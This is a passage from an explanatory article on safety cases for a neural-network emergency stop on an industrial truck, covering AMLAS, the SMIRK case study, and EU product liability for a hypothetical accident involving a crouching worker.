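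The manufacturer can write the sound entry only because it changed the truck. If the camera were the only means of stopping, the manufacturer would have to record that the truck may fail to stop for anyone, anywhere. The risk near the pallet also has to be tolerable assuming the network does nothing there. If it isn't, the manufacturer has to go back to the design, since information for users comes last in the order of preference.

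### Claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence

The documents in the technical file may not explain why, taken together, they show that the truck is safe. A safety case supplies that argument. Wolny and colleagues describe the argument as a tree of claims, in which each claim holds if the claims below it hold. A reasoning step connects one level to the next and may depend on assumptions. The lowest claims rest on evidence, meaning provable facts.

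Before the accident, a very short safety case for the camera-stop truck might have looked like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The truck is acceptably safe for people on foot in its customers' factories |
| Reasoning step | The truck hits people only when its stop function fails, so it is safe enough if failures are rare enough |
| Subclaim on failures | The stop function fails dangerously less than once in 1 million hours |
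| Evidence | 3.0 million hours without a dangerous failure |
| Subclaim on injuries | At that rate, the risk of injury is tolerable |
| Evidence | Estimates of speed, load, exposure and severity |
| Assumptions | The recorded hours resemble conditions at customers' sites, and reviewers noticed every failure |

After the accident, the record no longer supports the subclaim on failures, because it now supports only a rate of 1.6 per million hours. The subclaim on injuries is unaffected. The accident also casts doubt on an assumption, since most of the recorded hours may come from sites where no loading door faces the sun. Without an explanation of the miss, the manufacturer can't tell whether the subclaim on failures or the assumption was wrong.

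### AMLAS

A network needs a far more detailed tree. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a well-known published method for building one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its six stages, which produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Each of the five stages after scoping ends with its own argument, and these arguments together form the safety case for the network. The last column of this table applies the stages to the crouching worker.

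| Stage | What developers do | How it could have led to the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the network's task from the safety requirements of the whole machine | Nothing else on the truck had the task of catching a miss |
| 2. Requirements | Specify what the network must achieve in its operating conditions | Nobody required it to detect crouching people |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate images for development, internal tests and verification | Too few images showed people against low sun |
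| 4. Learning | Train the network and check it with the internal test images | The random seed produced a network with this weakness |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that had no influence on its training, or verify it formally | The verification images had the same gap as the training images |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network and test the whole machine in its operating conditions | No test took place near an open loading door |

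Several of these could be true at once. Since the manufacturer can't explain the miss, it doesn't know which stage to repeat and may have to review them all.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built it to publish a complete safety case along with the software. One of the researchers, Markus Borg, had earlier asked where the link from a safety requirement should lead when a neural network implements that requirement.

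The group believes this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. SMIRK combines a common type of detector, which draws boxes around objects and classifies them in a single pass, with a check for inputs unlike the training data. Its networks' outputs come without explanations. A complete safety case is therefore possible, at least on paper, without explanations of individual decisions.

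Borg and colleagues chose a minimal set of operating conditions and still ended up with a large safety case. They draw three lessons, all of which would apply to a truck manufacturer.

Simulated training data are especially limited for negative examples, which are images without pedestrians. A simulated factory might contain pallets and shelves but no coats on hooks, so a network that rarely raises a false alarm in the simulator could trigger a stop for every coat in a real factory.

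Developers also need training in how to evaluate object detectors, because the measures are not intuitive. A detector outputs a position as well as a label, so someone has to decide how far off a bounding box can be before it counts as a miss.

Choosing the formula that developers use to compare trained networks is also a safety decision. Suppose network A misses 1% of people and raises false alarms in 4% of empty scenes, while network B misses 2% and raises false alarms in 1%. If the formula adds the two percentages and the lower total is better, B is chosen with 3 against A's 5. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, A is chosen with 9 against B's 11. The team has to agree on how much each kind of error counts, and a safety case should give the reasons.

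SMIRK has never braked a real car. A manufacturer could copy the structure of its safety case, but the evidence in it does not apply to a factory.

### Criticisms of safety cases

Wolny and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI in machinery but acknowledge that these have weaknesses. One, which they take from work by Kläs and others on applying AMLAS, is that claims about what is "sufficient" depend on each other. Over many steps, the claim that the system is sufficiently safe is broken down into claims that the training data are of sufficient quality and that the trained network is sufficiently correct. How good the truck's training images have to be depends on how accurate the resulting network is, so a reviewer can't approve each branch of the argument separately.

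Where numerical limits on failure rates are available, separate teams can check the hardware and the neural network. One team could check that the camera, computer and brakes together fail no more than 0.5 times per million hours, and another that the network fails no more than 0.5 times over the same period. But no one knows how to translate a failure rate into a required quality of training data.

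There is also little evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Wolny and colleagues quote a 2021 paper that calls the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". They respond that the same is true of many methods in software and reliability engineering, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it doesn't show that they work. They also report a consensus among safety specialists that safety cases are the state of the art for AI, but this shows only what the specialists believe.

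In 2025, the group knew of no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, and the academic examples may have been too abstract for practitioners to use. Researchers also disagree on how to structure the argument. A manufacturer that follows all the available guidance can hardly be sure that a notified body will accept the result.

The better defence of safety cases is that relying on regulations and standards leaves gaps too. According to Wolny and colleagues, neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a product that meets its requirements is safe, and standards for machine learning are incomplete. A safety case at least shows where the argument for safety is weak. The manufacturer can then collect field data on the doubtful assumptions and, as the argument gets stronger, sell more machines and let them run with less supervision. The group proposes to develop an open example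 of a safety case for machinery that anyone can criticise.

Machinery standards do not require any of this. ISO 13849, IEC 61508, TR 5469 and its successor do not deal with safety cases. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI, treats the safety case as a central product of development, and UL 4600 sets out how to judge whether one is reasonably complete. The truck's manufacturer could borrow from both and put the safety case in its technical file. The safety case would be most useful after an accident, when the manufacturer has to work out quickly which of its claims are still valid.

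### Liability for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and explicitly includes software. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The injured person doesn't have to be the buyer, so a factory worker can claim. The factory can't recover the cost of damaged pallets this way, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

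The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Two sets of rules make the claimant's case easier to prove.

The first is disclosure. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. They can also require the manufacturer to present evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, the manufacturer may have to compile new documents from the evidence it has.

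The second is a set of presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut. A court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

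If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The Council of the European Union's text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant also doesn't have to explain why the AI makes the link hard to prove.

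EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and some will be late. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it covers software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria had a draft but no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) by the software developer and blogger Januschewsky. A directive binds governments, not companies, so a worker injured by a truck sold during such a gap would probably have to rely on the older national rules.

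### The crouching worker's claim

Suppose the manufacturer sold the truck in Germany in March 2027, it hit the crouching worker in March 2029, and he sues the manufacturer. He has to prove that the truck was defective and that the defect led to his injury, but not why the network missed him. The defect can be as simple as the truck not stopping for a person in plain view.

He would first ask for the 23 images, the scores, the brake log, the test reports and any recordings of near misses. The manufacturer might object that the Machinery Regulation allows certain data "exclusively" for showing conformity to authorities. A court would have to decide whether that limits disclosure, but the objection would not cover test reports or a separate incident record. The court cannot order the manufacturer to hand over an explanation that nobody has, but it could order it to hand over any heat maps its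 engineers have made of the incident. The worker's lawyer may then present a bright patch on a yellow jacket as the cause, and the manufacturer would have to explain to the court that such a map proves little.

The worker could argue that this was an obvious malfunction because the truck drove at full speed towards a visible person for more than two seconds and never braked. The manufacturer would reply that every part worked as designed and that even a PL d stop function fails occasionally. The Council of the European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody disputes the defect. A court might hesitate to call the truck's malfunction obvious when the manufacturer disputes that there was a defect.

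He could also argue that the truck broke a mandatory requirement. Under Annex III, errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and the truck's record no longer supports PL d. The manufacturer has a good answer on PL d, because neither side can prove whether the truck meets it. One failure in 3.0 million hours is consistent with rates from about 0.02 to about 1.6 per million hours, with 95% confidence in each bound, and the PL d limit of 1 falls within that range. On logic errors, the manufacturer would reply that the annex makes allowance for what the state of the art cannot achieve, but the worker could answer that a laser scanner was available all along.

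The rule for complex cases probably suits him best, because his expert would have to explain a network that its own makers can't explain, which is close to the example in the recitals. He still has to show that a defect is likely. If the manufacturer had run the staged test described earlier, in which the network missed 12 of 60 dummies with the door open, disclosure would give him those results. The manufacturer would then find it hard to defend a truck with that miss rate beside a sunny doorway.

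The manufacturer could point out that such conditions are rare and that the truck is very safe on average across all factories. That average matters to the manufacturer's risk estimate, but the worker was entitled to expect a certain level of safety where he was working, and sun through a loading door is foreseeable. No court has yet applied the directive to such a case, but the worker seems to have the stronger argument.

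If the court presumes a defect, the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption, so it now needs an explanation for the incident. A record showing that someone had covered the camera might be enough, but saying that it does not know why the network missed the person is not.

The manufacturer could fall back on a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The manufacturer would argue that no method could have picked out this combination of posture, clothing and light from countless others. The worker would argue that discovering a defect is different from explaining it, and that a test with a dummy on a sunny morning was enough to discover this one. He could add that researchers had warned since at least 2021 that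 trained networks can fail on inputs nobody has tested. It is an open question whether a manufacturer can call a defect undiscoverable when it knew that some such defect was likely.

The defence may be weaker still if the manufacturer can send the truck software updates. The truck then remains within the manufacturer's control after the sale, so knowledge gained later can also count. The directive also lets countries keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product.

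Blaming the factory for leaving the door open would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker. Only the worker's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, could reduce it. A warning in the manual can influence what safety people are entitled to expect, but it can't exclude liability. The unsound entry could hurt the manufacturer, because its mention of low sun suggests that the manufacturer knew of the danger and chose to warn about it instead of fitting a scanner.

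Releasing a better network after the accident does not by itself make the old one defective, but a court must take a recall into account when deciding whether the old one was defective. That is no reason to delay a recall that the Machinery Regulation requires.

The worker has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. In this example, the deadline could be March 2032 or later, though his right normally expires ten years after the sale, in March 2037. Where the one-year duty to keep decision data applies, it would have ended in March 2030. A manufacturer that deleted the images then could no longer disclose them or use them in its defence, and without them the worker could more easily show that proving his case was excessively difficult.
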